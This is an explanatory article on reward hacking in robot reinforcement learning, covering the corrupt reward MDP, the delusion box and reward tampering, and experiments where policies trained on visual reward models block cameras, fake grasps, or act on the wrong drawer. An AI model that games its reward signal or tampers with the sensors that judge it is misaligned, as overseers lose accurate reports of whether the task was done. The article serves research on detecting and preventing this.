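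Graded scores produce a similar effect. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyses this effect in language models when a method generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The chosen answer scores at least as high as a new one on the same flawed measure with probability n/(n + 1), or 99% for n = 99, while the shortfall in true reward can grow in proportion to √n. If a robot makes 100 equally good attempts and their scores contain normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring attempt will have an error of about 2.5 on average. With 1,000 attempts, the average is about 3.2. Scoring that attempt again would expose a random error but not one caused by the position of the arm, which would recur.

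### Why the fake beats the real task

A detector with an overall false-success rate of 1% can have a much higher rate in one situation. Suppose the arm ends up in front of the camera in 2% of failures early in training, and the detector then reports success half the time. If it makes no other false reports, its overall rate is 1%. With the same detector, a policy that always leaves the arm there raises the rate to 50%, and one that also finds the angle most likely to cause a false report might reach 95%.

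Now let the robot manage the real task 60% of the time. A policy that fakes success in a share f of its episodes earns on average:

0.95f + 0.60(1 − f) = 0.60 + 0.35f

The reward rises steadily with f, so training keeps pushing f towards 1. The robot also practises the real task less and less, so its 60% is unlikely to improve enough to compete.

Discounting can make faking the task worth more than doing it, even for a robot that never fails at the real task. Suppose the fake takes 10 steps and succeeds 95% of the time, the real task takes 60 steps and succeeds 60% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the reward by 1%. The fake is then worth 0.95 · 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.86, and the real task is worth 0.60 · 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.33. If the robot never failed, the real task would still be worth only 0.55.

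### Low error during testing is no guarantee

An engineer who tested this detector on the robot's early attempts would have found it 99% accurate on failures. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that optimizing a learned reward changes which outcomes the policy produces, so it may produce many that were rare or missing in the data used to learn the reward. Good predictions on that data therefore don't guarantee good behaviour on the new outcomes. In robot training, *CriticHack* (2026) documents a visual reward that increased how often the policy acted on the wrong object.

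A theorem in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) separates the two quantities that matter. It limits the regret, which is how far the trained policy falls short of the best one under the true objective. That objective also charges a policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. In simplified notation, the limit is:

regret ≤ (β/2) · C · V

β sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the starting policy. V is the variance of the reward error in the sampled data. C is the largest factor by which any outcome becomes more common than in that data, either under the trained policy or under the policies on a path from it to the ideal one.

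Testing a detector on old data measures only V. Suppose an error of size 1 affects a share q of the sampled attempts, so V is about q. If the trained policy produces the error in a share f of its attempts, C is at least f/q, and C · V is at least about f, however rare the error was in the data. If the policy ends up causing the error every time, the limit is as loose for an error that affected one sampled attempt per thousand as for one that affected one per hundred. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so a loose limit doesn't mean that training will go wrong, but a low V alone can't rule that out.

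### Turning objects until the detector fails

A robot that handles objects also controls how they appear to the camera. It can lay a cup on its side, turn the handle away or hold the cup close to the lens. If the detector labels a tipped red cup on the table as "bowl", the cup reward rises by a point.

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, searched for such failures with detailed 3D models of 30 familiar objects, including a school bus and a fire truck. The image classifier Inception-v3 named the objects correctly in 83% of ordinary views. When the researchers placed the objects at random positions and angles, it labeled the median object correctly only 3% of the time. Turning an object 8 to 10 degrees could change a correct label to a wrong one. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different set of images, also failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 got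 wrong.

The 3% figure overstates the problem for a cup on a table. The random positions included distant ones, where an object fills little of the image, and most of the correct labels came from close views. Across the 30 objects, the search produced wrong labels from 990 of the classifier's 1,000 classes, so some object in some pose could falsely trigger a reward based on almost any label. Adding the failures to the training data barely helped the classifier recognize other objects of the same class.

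Later networks are much more robust. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) cites a failure rate of 14.5% over random poses for a version of EfficientNet, the most robust open network in an earlier comparison of 37 networks. A robot that tried seven random orientations of an object would have about a two-in-three chance of finding a failure if failures were spread evenly over objects. They are not spread evenly, because EfficientNet was right in all 180 orientations for six of the paper's 51 objects and so must have failed more often on others.

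They then asked people and models to choose between two names for each object. With rotated objects, people were right 98.9% of the time and the best of five vision networks was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, because nearly half of the rotated images were ones that EfficientNet had failed on. On the rest, the best network reached 82%. Among the vision-language models, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, while the GPT-4 and Claude models of the time did clearly worse on rotated objects than on upright ones. Some models can therefore recognize objects in unusual poses, but a designer cannot assume that a generally capable model will.

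Changes of viewpoint still cause errors in recent tests. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), the accuracy of general-purpose vision networks typically fell as the view moved away from the reference images. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) reports that nine open vision-language models averaged 84.2% accuracy at telling whether an object had rotated, but only 37.1% at judging whether the rotation passed 90°. Guessing would score 33.3% on the second task, and people scored 93.3%. Closed models did better overall but had the same weakness. If such a model rewarded a robot for giving a valve a quarter turn, the reward would barely depend on how far the valve had moved.

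*4MT-VLM* (2026) tests whether models recognise a whole scene from a new angle. Guessing would score 25%, and none of the fourteen open models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, scored above 31% after the viewpoint changed. The closed model GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 15% and 75% across the test's settings. When the viewpoint changed by 135°, sixteen models together were right 15% of the time. Random guesses would not score that far below 25%, so the models must have favoured particular wrong answers. A policy can learn to exploit such errors.

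### The Corrupt Reward MDP

Everitt and colleagues extended the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process (MDP), to a Corrupt Reward MDP by adding a corruption function C. If the true reward in state s is Ṙ(s), the agent receives the observed reward

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

Where the reward is accurate, C_s leaves it unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In that state, C turns every true reward into 1, the maximum. The cup scene fits the same scheme, apart from the scale of the numbers. Ṙ is the intended reward, R̂ is the implemented reward, and when the arm hides cup-22, C turns −2 into −1.

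Their first result is a "no free lunch" theorem. If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, then every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as the worst that any policy can suffer. (Regret here is the true reward that the agent misses compared with an agent that knows everything about its environment.) The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world:

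1. In the mirror world, the true reward in each state is 1 − Ṙ(s).
2. The mirror world's corruption function reverses this change, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds.
3. The agent therefore acts in the same way in both.
4. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so a good result in one means a bad result in the other.

Either the house robot's high reward in the shower or its reward for baking cakes may be false, and it is impossible to tell which from the rewards alone.

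So the designer has to assume something about the errors. Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are known to be safe and that at most q of the others are corrupt. They also make the environment easy by assuming that high rewards are plentiful and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even then, an agent that maximizes observed reward can do almost as badly as possible. With 100 states that might be corrupt, it can lose 0.99 reward per step, out of a possible 1.

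The same holds for an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximize true reward. Because it cannot check which states are corrupt, it prefers the state with the most promising reading, and that state may be corrupt. Giving the cup robot a goal about the cups themselves instead of the score would not solve this problem if the detector were its only source of information about them.

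### Richer data and randomized choice

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. If the shower inflates the reward, the agent gets no reading from elsewhere that could reveal the error. Everitt and colleagues' first remedy, decoupled reinforcement learning, lets the agent learn the reward of one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

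An agent can provably learn the whole true reward function if, for each state, information about its reward is available from a safe state or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of sources that can be wrong. In the second case, a majority vote must be right, so five sources are enough when q = 2. A careful human evaluation back in the laboratory would count as a safe source. Watching what a person does is less reliable, because a person's action mostly reveals the value of situations reachable from the current one, and the robot may misperceive the action there.

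The vote depends on the limit q being right. If one of five cameras around the table is blocked, the other four would outvote it. But if all five feed the same detector and it labels the red measuring jug "red cup" from every side, all five votes are wrong.

The second remedy needs no extra data. A quantilising agent visits every state, lists those whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, picks one at random and stays there. An agent that always takes the maximum is certain to choose the corrupt state if that state has the highest reading, while a random choice will probably avoid it if most states on the list are good. Under the easy-environment assumptions, and with δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), where |S| is the number of states, the regret per step is at most:

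1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06.

Everitt and colleagues tried both kinds of agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Between one and four goal tiles paid a real 0.9, and empty tiles paid 0.1. The ordinary agent used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience. The averages below come from 100 runs of a million steps each:

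| Goal tiles | Agent | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q-learning | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| 1 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 4 | Q-learning | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| 4 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Q-learning found the corrupt tile and stayed on it, so anyone monitoring only the observed reward would have thought it had succeeded. With four goal tiles, the quantilising agent usually picked a real one, but its results varied widely between runs because each run depended on a single choice. With one goal tile, its true reward was little better than Q-learning's and well below the 0.45 that choosing between the goal and the corrupt tile with equal probability would give. Lowering the threshold δ to 0.2 raised its true reward to 0.38.

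Random choice helps only if good outcomes outnumber corrupt ones. A robot arm can block a camera from thousands of slightly different positions, but tidying a table may take one long, precise sequence of movements. Choosing at random among whole policies does not solve this because, as Everitt and colleagues note, many policies may collect their reward from the same corrupt state by different routes.

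The model also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in, so it does not cover cases where the signal about the state can be corrupt too. Such cases are normal for a robot whose detector supplies both the reward and its knowledge of where the cups are.

### Tampering with the reward's input

Besides exploiting existing perception errors, an agent may be able to change the sensor. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* describes a hypothetical extreme version, the delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program that determines how the box changes the real observation.

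A reinforcement-learning agent's reward is part of its observation, so the best program for the box outputs a reward of 1 forever. Ring and Orseau work out how confident the agent must be that the box exists before it uses it. Let P be the probability that it exists and r the average reward available without it. Using the box is worth more than P. Not using it is worth less than P · r + (1 − P) · 1, even if the agent would get a perfect reward in a world without the box. The first exceeds the second once

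P > 1/(2 − r).

If honest work earns an average of 0.6, the agent will use the box by the time it is 71% sure that the box exists, or 95% sure if honest work earns 0.95. Of the four kinds of agent considered, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the box, because it can learn nothing from observations it wrote itself.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of interference reward-function input tampering. The agent corrupts the information that goes into the program that computes the reward, but leaves the program itself intact. The paper's example is a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area. The reward function receives only an image of the four tiles to the agent's upper right, and it gives reward for each diamond that the latest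 image shows in the goal area.

Two special tiles let the agent add a fake diamond or a fake rock to the image. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to small pictures taped to the camera lens, which stay in view wherever the agent goes. The agent earns the most by visiting the diamond tile until all four parts of the image show a diamond, and then walking to the goal area. It never has to push a real diamond. If it adds a fifth fake, all the fakes disappear.

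In this grid, the agent and the reward function share one image, so the agent has a reason not to cover it with fakes, because it needs the image to find its way. That reason disappears if the reward comes from a separate sensor. For example, a robot may steer by a camera on its wrist while a camera above the table supplies the reward. If the robot pushed the overhead camera aside, it could still see everything it needs for its next movement, so it would gain reward without losing useful information. Everitt and colleagues conclude that separate observations strengthen the net incentive to tamper. Many robot set-ups have this arrangement because a fixed camera usually gives a better view of the finished task.

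### Visiting, creating and altering

An agent can obtain a false reward from perception in several ways, and a test that catches one may miss another:

| What the agent does | Example with cups | What the designer would have to test |
|---|---|---|
| Visits a situation that the detector already misreads | Parks where a reflection looks like a red cup in the bin | The detector in the places the robot can reach |
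| Creates a situation that the detector misreads | Stacks two red cups so that they merge into one | The detector on arrangements the robot can make |
| Alters the sensor | Tilts the overhead camera away from the table | Whether the robot can reach the camera |

Everitt and colleagues define tampering as changing how the observation relates to the facts that matter for the task, beyond the range the designer intended. They do not count visiting as tampering. Holding a picture in front of the camera is tampering by this definition, even though the camera still accurately shows what is in front of it. A robot that turns its head also changes what the camera shows, but designers normally intend it to do so.

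The arm that hides cup-22 falls between creating and altering. Some blocking is normal, because the robot must reach across the table to pick up a cup. Holding the arm there for the rest of the episode is probably outside the intended range, but measuring the camera cannot establish that. Skalse and colleagues call the distinction between tampering and other reward hacking somewhat imprecise, since a reward function could in principle forbid tampering if its effects appeared in the state. The loss of reward is the same in every case, so the distinction is more useful for finding the fault than for judging its severity.

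### The flipped Lego brick

Even when perception is perfect, an agent can get reward without doing the task. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), a simulated arm had to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The simulator supplied the exact positions of both bricks. Part of the reward was for grasping the first brick. The program counted the brick as grasped if it was 3 cm above the table, on the assumption that it could be that high only if the arm was holding it.

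One version of the program measured the height at the wrong point on the brick, and the agent learned to flip the brick over, which raised that point without a grasp. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the point as the bottom face of the red brick. It suggests that success should also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick.

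In the notation from the cup example, L̂ was equal to L and the error was in f. A better camera would not have changed the reward, because the flipped brick's position was already reported accurately. The researchers could see the mistake in a video and correct the formula, and their final policies completed the full stack from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions. Correcting f would not help with a robot that hides cups, because "no red cup is on the table" is already the condition the designer intends.

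An engineer with a simulator can tell a faulty reward formula from faulty perception by computing the reward from the true object positions and retraining. If the robot still flips the brick, the formula is wrong, and if it stops hiding cups, perception was the cause. The test can miss combinations of the two, such as a formula that is harmless with exact positions but magnifies small position errors.

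### Does the robot have to intend to deceive?

The arithmetic above does not assume that a robot exploiting a detector knows about it or wants to fool it. At first the robot's movements are partly random, and its arm sometimes stops in front of a cup. The reward is higher when this happens, so the training algorithm makes the preceding movements more likely. After enough repetitions the robot blocks the camera in nearly every episode, though its policy may contain nothing that represents a camera.

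Skalse and colleagues likewise treat optimization as a search that tends to move towards policies with higher reward. The search can be very crude. Alcorn and colleagues drew positions and angles at random, with no information about how the classifier worked, and found most of their misread poses this way. Reinforcement learning also tries things at random without that information, then repeats whatever was rewarded.

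Behaviour that results from such a search can look deliberate. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp a ball using human judgements of its attempts. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it appeared to be holding the ball. This fooled the evaluators, but their approval of movements that looked like grasps is enough to explain the result. Ring and Orseau write that even their far more capable imagined agent is, from its own perspective, "just doing its job."

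Knowledge of the detector would still help an agent exploit its errors. A policy trained only by trial and error can exploit an error only after exploration finds it, so a detector flaw that requires a rare series of ten precise movements may go unused throughout training. An agent that can predict the detector's output could plan those movements and carry them out correctly the first time, and the earlier training records would contain no false rewards to warn the designer.

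## What happened when robots were trained on visual rewards?

Most experiments on faulty visual rewards use visual reward models, which have no object table to inspect. These models make many of the same mistakes as a perception module, such as confusing two objects or treating "near the pot" as "in the pot". But a designer can't tell from their scores which mistake occurred, and can infer little from their error rates about those of a detector.

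The little direct evidence about detector-based rewards comes mainly from Shahriar and colleagues' arm, which tried to exploit false masks, and Hu and colleagues' toy search, which relied on recorded demonstrations. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) mention that robot rewards often depend on fragile rules, such as tracking coloured pixels in part of a camera image. Their experiments use a vision-language model instead.

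### The hand in front of the camera

Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand from 2017 that hovered between the camera and the ball. The people who judged its attempts thought it was grasping the ball, but a second viewpoint would have shown them that the hand was empty.

A single image contains little information about depth, so a hand can stop at many points along the camera's line of sight and still seem to touch the ball. Vision-language models have the same weakness. In FetchReach, a simulated task where a gripper must reach a red target, arms trained on such a model's scores learned to line up with the target in the camera's view without reaching it. Randomly changing the camera angle during training prevented most of this. This is minor evidence, since it covers one simple task in which a different angle immediately exposes the error.

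### Rewards all over the map

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), Huang, Liu and colleagues trained agents in three games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game, the agent must first fetch a key and leave the room. Minigrid is a grid world with long sequences of instructions, and Crafter is a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The games rarely give rewards, so the agents also received a bonus from a visual reward model. The model converts the agent's behaviour and the current instruction into two lists of numbers, and the bonus depends on how similar the lists are.

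The game's own score provided an independent measure of success. For comparison, other agents received either no bonus or a novelty bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The table gives the scores for one of the two visual reward models, along with a repaired version called BiMI:

| Reward added to the game's own | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
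| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Visual reward | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Visual reward with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Visual reward with BiMI, plus novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In every game, agents trained with the unrepaired visual reward did worse than agents given no bonus, though only slightly in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Huang and colleagues mapped where agents earned the reward in that game and found that they earned it across large areas of the room, including for falling off cliffs. In Minigrid, the model also missed many real successes, perhaps because it had not been trained on such abstract shapes.

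They then tested the model on deliberately mismatched behaviour and instructions by reversing recordings, adding "do not" to instructions, swapping the order of two tasks and cutting off the second task. The scores stayed high even though the behaviour no longer fulfilled the instruction. Part of the problem is that similar wording, such as "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill", can produce similar numbers.

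BiMI makes two changes. It pays once, and only if the similarity passes a threshold set using examples of correct behaviour. It also pays less for an instruction that seems fulfilled too often:

reward = max(1[similarity ≥ threshold] − p, 0)

The bracket equals 1 if the similarity passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. The deduction p is the share of steps in the previous training round at which the instruction seemed fulfilled. If the model detects "climb the ladder" in 40% of steps, the reward for climbing it drops to 0.6. But the deduction can also penalise real success. A cup that stays in the bin counts as "in the bin" in every later frame, so a robot that bins it quickly would raise p and reduce its own reward.

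BiMI tripled the visual reward's score in Minigrid and raised it by 14% in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but lowered it by 15% in Crafter. Adding the novelty bonus helped in all three games, but the combination was clearly better than the novelty bonus alone only in *Montezuma's Revenge*. It was about equal in Minigrid and much worse in Crafter.

### Closed drawers and hovering toys

*RoboReward* describes similar errors on a real robot. A WidowX arm had to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel or pull open a drawer. It started with a policy learned from demonstrations and trained for 6,000 steps, with a reward at the end of each episode. The reward came from a person, who gave 1 for success and 0 otherwise, or from one of two models, which scored progress from 1 to 5. One was RoboReward 8B, and the other was Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robot data. The researchers then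 measured each policy's success rate over 20 trials:

| Source of reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Gemini scored some episodes incorrectly. For example, it gave 5 out of 5 when the gripper slipped to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed closed, but 2 out of 5 when the arm opened the drawer. It also gave 5 out of 5 when the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel.

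The researchers asked Gemini to describe the same videos. It identified the drawer, the handle and a can of green beans in the background, but it made mistakes about relations and events. It described a firm grasp and a pull in the first video, ended its account of the second before the drawer opened, and added a placement to the third. An object detector would not have corrected these mistakes, even if it had listed everything on the table correctly.

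Some of the differences are uncertain because there were few trials. The ten-point gap between the person and RoboReward on the drawer task, for example, is a difference of two trials. The person and the models also used different scales, so the comparison doesn't measure accuracy alone. In simulation, policies trained on learned progress scores improved faster than those trained on a learned yes-or-no score, so the wider scale probably didn't put the models at a disadvantage.

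On a benchmark of 2,831 robot videos, Gemini's scores were off by an average of 0.91 points and RoboReward's by 0.67. In simulation, scoring accuracy on held-out episodes correlated strongly with how well the trained policy performed (r = 0.83). But average error counts scores that are too high and too low equally. Scoring a closed drawer as 5 instead of 1 adds as much error as scoring an open drawer as 1 instead of 5.

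RoboReward's training data included artificial failures. The researchers made these from videos of successful episodes, either by changing the instruction or by cutting the video off before the robot had finished. A video of a pepper going into a pot became a failed attempt to put it on a shelf. Without these examples, the average error of a smaller version, RoboReward 4B, rose from 0.85 to 1.45. Even with them, this version often rewarded work on the wrong object when another laboratory used it for training.

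### The bowl and the corn

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) compared RoboReward 4B with their own visual reward model, Robometer. Their Franka arm had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. The starting policy succeeded 20% of the time. After 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, the policy trained with Robometer succeeded in 85% of 20 trials and the one trained with RoboReward in 55%.

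The reward model also decided when an episode had succeeded and should end. RoboReward often gave 5 out of 5 when the arm moved an object other than the bowl, a kind of failure that *CriticHack* also documents. The counts of declared successes during training show how often the two models were wrong:

| Reward model | Real successes | False successes |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 4B | 6 | 45 |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 |

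Ending the episode made a false success more valuable. Until the model marked the task as successful, the arm received a penalty at each step of 1 point minus the model's progress score, which ran from 0 to 1. An episode that was never marked successful lasted 240 steps. If the arm moved the wrong object and the model ended the episode at step 60, the policy avoided a penalty of up to 1 point on each of the remaining 180 steps.

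The two models judged different episodes because each trained its own policy, and the counts leave out real successes that a model missed. The RoboReward policy improved from 20% to 55% even though 88% of its credited successes were false, perhaps because the progress scores still favoured useful movements often enough.

In a second task, the arm had to put corn into a pot and then put the lid on. The task is in effect a reward machine, because a declared success in the first stage moves the arm on to the second. The starting policy tended to drop the corn near the pot. RoboReward often scored this 5 out of 5, so the arm moved on to the lid stage, where the penalty for each step was one point smaller. After training, the policy dropped corn into various parts of the dish rack, and its success rate was still 20%. The policy trained with Robometer reached 70%.

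Robometer had learned to give zero progress to a video paired with the instruction for a different task, and had also learned from comparisons between successful and failed attempts. This may explain its advantage. Despite its perfect record in the bowl task, it can still reward failure. When Liang and colleagues tested it on 100 recorded episodes from seven other tasks, it detected an average of 77% of the failures, and only 54% when the task was folding a towel.

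The ranking of the two models also depends on the test. In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how well reward models estimate progress at each step on a scale from 0 to 1. Robometer's average error was 0.366, against 0.275 for RoboReward 4B. But the correct answers followed the researchers' own rule for how progress should rise and fall, so the result may partly reflect a different idea of progress. The test does not show which model would train a better policy.

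### High reward without a single success

Gumbsch and colleagues report the clearest case of reward diverging from success. In their Assemble-Nut experiment, a simulated arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. Its only reward came from a general-purpose vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which classified the task as complete or incomplete after every step. The simulator provided the correct classification for comparison. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose, but the arm never completed the task. The model often classified the task as complete too early, for example while the arm was still picking up the nut.

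Gumbsch and colleagues set up this experiment to make reward hacking easy to see. The model judged every step, so each episode had many chances for a false report. In their main experiments, the model judged each episode only once, at the end.

They also measured the model's errors on three successful demonstrations, which they cut off at every possible point to get many unfinished examples. With the original instruction, the model rewarded 5.3% of the unfinished clips and 0.6% of the finished ones. If those rates applied to whole episodes, the false-success rate a would be 5.3% and the false-failure rate b would be 99.4%. Since a + b exceeds 1, a policy that succeeded more often would earn less reward on average, even if the errors were random.

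Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction without retraining the model. A second vision-language model receives a demonstration, the current instruction, its error rates and five clips that the first model misjudged. It then proposes a new instruction, which replaces the old one if it scores higher on:

share of unfinished clips not rewarded + 0.01 · share of finished clips rewarded

This repeats for 100 rounds, in ten separate runs. Recognising real successes has a weight of only 0.01, so recognising all of them raises the score as much as removing one percentage point of false positives. An instruction that never gives a reward therefore scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. Several runs are needed because a run rarely recovers once it reaches such an instruction.

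The new instructions eliminated false positives on the demonstrations, though often at a high cost in missed successes:

| Task | Unfinished clips rewarded, before → after | Finished clips rewarded, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its place | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Put a nut on a peg (Assemble-Nut) | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Put a square nut on a peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |
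| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |

The original Assemble-Nut instruction was to pick up a nut and place it onto a peg. The new one described a grey circular nut and a red peg, required the nut to be fully seated with no visible gap, and told the model to judge the final frame. One of the stranger instructions described a blue stick as red, apparently because the model perceived it that way. Another, for closing a box, required the gripper to be holding the box off the table and never mentioned the lid.

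Such instructions can fit a few demonstrations without describing the task. Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that the method could overfit if visual conditions change between the demonstrations and training. The tests that produced the zeros used only successful demonstrations, so they included none of the strange failures a policy might discover later. Still, policies trained with alternative box-closing instructions reached similar success rates.

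The new instructions generally led to better policies. In the simulated benchmark that includes Assemble-Nut, they raised success rates by up to 40%. RoboReward 8B, which had worked well on the WidowX arm, produced no successful policies in this benchmark, possibly because it had learned from videos of real robots.

They also trained a real Franka arm to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 episodes, the policy trained with the new instruction had a success rate 20% higher than the one trained with the original, and it matched a policy trained on a hand-written success test. Like the height test for the Lego brick, this test measured something that normally accompanies success. It used only the gripper's position, so it was reliable as long as the lid stayed in the gripper.

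### Are false positives always worse than false negatives?

Huang and colleagues compared the effects of missing and false rewards using an artificial reward whose errors they could control. In one version, they removed the reward from x% of the places where the agent should have received it. In the other, they kept all the correct rewards and added a one-off reward of 0.1 at locations covering x% of the map. The false rewards reduced the final score more than the missing ones did.

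But the two versions can have very different amounts of error at the same x. Suppose a map has 1,000 locations and ten subgoals worth 1 point each. With x = 10%, the first version removes one reward worth 1 point, while the second adds 100 false rewards worth 10 points in total. The experiment shows small false rewards scattered over a map can do a lot of damage, but it doesn't compare equal amounts of error.

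Their theoretical argument treats the visual reward as an estimate of how much reward the agent can still earn. In simplified form, the loss caused by a bad estimate is at most:

c · (U + O)

U is the sum of the underestimates along the path of the best policy, O is the sum of the overestimates along the path of the policy in training, and c is a constant. Training moves a policy towards situations with high reward, so the policy will tend to visit overestimated situations more often. If the estimates are low enough, O cannot be positive. However, the formula gives only an upper limit, and a reward that is always zero would meet this condition while giving the policy nothing to learn from.

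For random errors, the answer depends on how often the robot succeeds. Suppose an engineer wants to tell which of two policies is better from their average rewards. The table gives the approximate number of episodes per policy needed for the expected difference to be twice its standard error:

| Reward errors | Success rates of 2% and 4% | Success rates of 50% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 580 | 200 |
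| 5% of failures rewarded | 1,600 | 210 |
| 70% of successes not rewarded | 1,980 | 1,220 |

When success is rare, rewarding 5% of failures is almost as harmful as missing 70% of successes, because there are so many failures. Once the robot succeeds about half the time, rewarding 5% of failures hardly matters, but missing 70% of successes makes the comparison take about six times as long. A strict reward can therefore make sense early in training and become wasteful later.

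The stick-pulling task is the extreme case. Its original instruction produced no false positives on the demonstrations, but it rewarded none of the real successes. The new instruction was better because it rewarded 41.3% of them.

The comparison also depends on what counts as a false positive. Huang and colleagues include any reward for behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction. By that definition, giving 3 out of 5 for a half-finished task is a false positive, yet such progress scores sped up learning in the *RoboReward* simulations. Huang and colleagues accept that partial credit can help exploration, and that their games, where real rewards were extremely rare, may exaggerate the harm of false positives. Partial credit is less risky if finishing the task always earns a higher score. The closed drawer got 5 out of 5, the score meant for a fully open one, so the robot could not improve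 its score by opening it.

False negatives can also affect what a policy learns if they follow a pattern. If a detector recognises a red cup in the bin only when the cup lies on its side, a robot that places cups upright would get no reward. It would learn to drop them in sideways, even if some of them break.

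## When does training teach a robot to act on the wrong object?

A robot told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet may competently open the top one instead. This is a wrong-object failure, in which a robot performs the requested action on an object other than the one named. General-purpose robot policies already fail this way. *InstructMove* (2026) examines 18 episodes in which the policy π0.5 failed to reach the named object. In most of them, the arm lifted a different object, usually one with a similar colour or shape. For example, when the instruction named a "yellow lemon", the arm went to a yellow bottle of lotion.

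These failures matter more if training makes them more common. *CriticHack* measured how often a robot failed in these ways before and after training with a visual reward model.

### The wrong drawer

The first task takes place in simulation. A cabinet has three drawers, the top one already partly open, and the instruction is "open the middle drawer". The simulator records where every drawer is, so the researchers could sort the episodes without relying on a camera or a reward model:

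- Success: the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open.
- Wrong-object failure: the middle drawer does not, and the top drawer has opened more than 20 mm further.
- Other failure: every other unsuccessful episode.

The robot used a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps into a short sequence of movements. It learned from 167 demonstrations. In 512 test episodes, it succeeded 88 times, opened the top drawer 72 times and failed in some other way 352 times.

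The researchers then trained this policy further by reinforcement learning, with 5,040 episodes per run. In five runs, the reward at the end of each episode came from Robometer, the visual reward model of Liang and colleagues. Robometer received eight camera frames and the instruction, and the reward was its estimate of the probability that the task was done. In five control runs, the reward was the true opening of the middle drawer as a share of 54 mm, up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the average changes in percentage points:

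| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

During training with Robometer, the success rate rose from 17% to 27%, but wrong-object failures also rose, from 14% to 25%. An engineer who watched only the success rate would have concluded that Robometer worked. Robometer added 9.2 percentage points more wrong-object failures than the true reward did (95% interval 5.4 to 13.0). Adding three more runs per reward lowered the estimate to 8.3 points. The 20 mm cutoff made little difference, since cutoffs from 5 to 50 mm gave gaps of 7.9 to 10.9 points in the original runs.

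Even the gain in success overstates the improvement. Across all eight Robometer runs, the robot also opened the top drawer in about half of the added successes, compared with about a quarter with the true reward.

### A second reward model and a real arm

The result was worse in three runs with RoboReward 8B, where wrong-object failures rose by 11.6 points and successes by 5.9. *RoboReward* tested 22 models, and this one had the lowest error. The paper also found that more accurate models trained better policies, but it judged policies by their success rates, which rose in these three runs too.

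The researchers also tried the reward from the Robometer paper's own robot-arm experiments, which penalizes each step until the model signals success. Wrong-object failures rose by 11.1 points and successes by 5.7. In a separate collection of drawer episodes, Robometer signaled success in 89% of the wrong-object failures and only 73% of the real successes. The signal came at step 236 of 300 on average in the failures and step 295 in the successes, so under this reward, opening the wrong drawer would stop the penalties sooner.

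For a physical test, the researchers copied policies trained in simulation to a Franka arm facing a cabinet with the same dimensions. Each row below covers 120 trials, and each of the two trained rows pools three training runs:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
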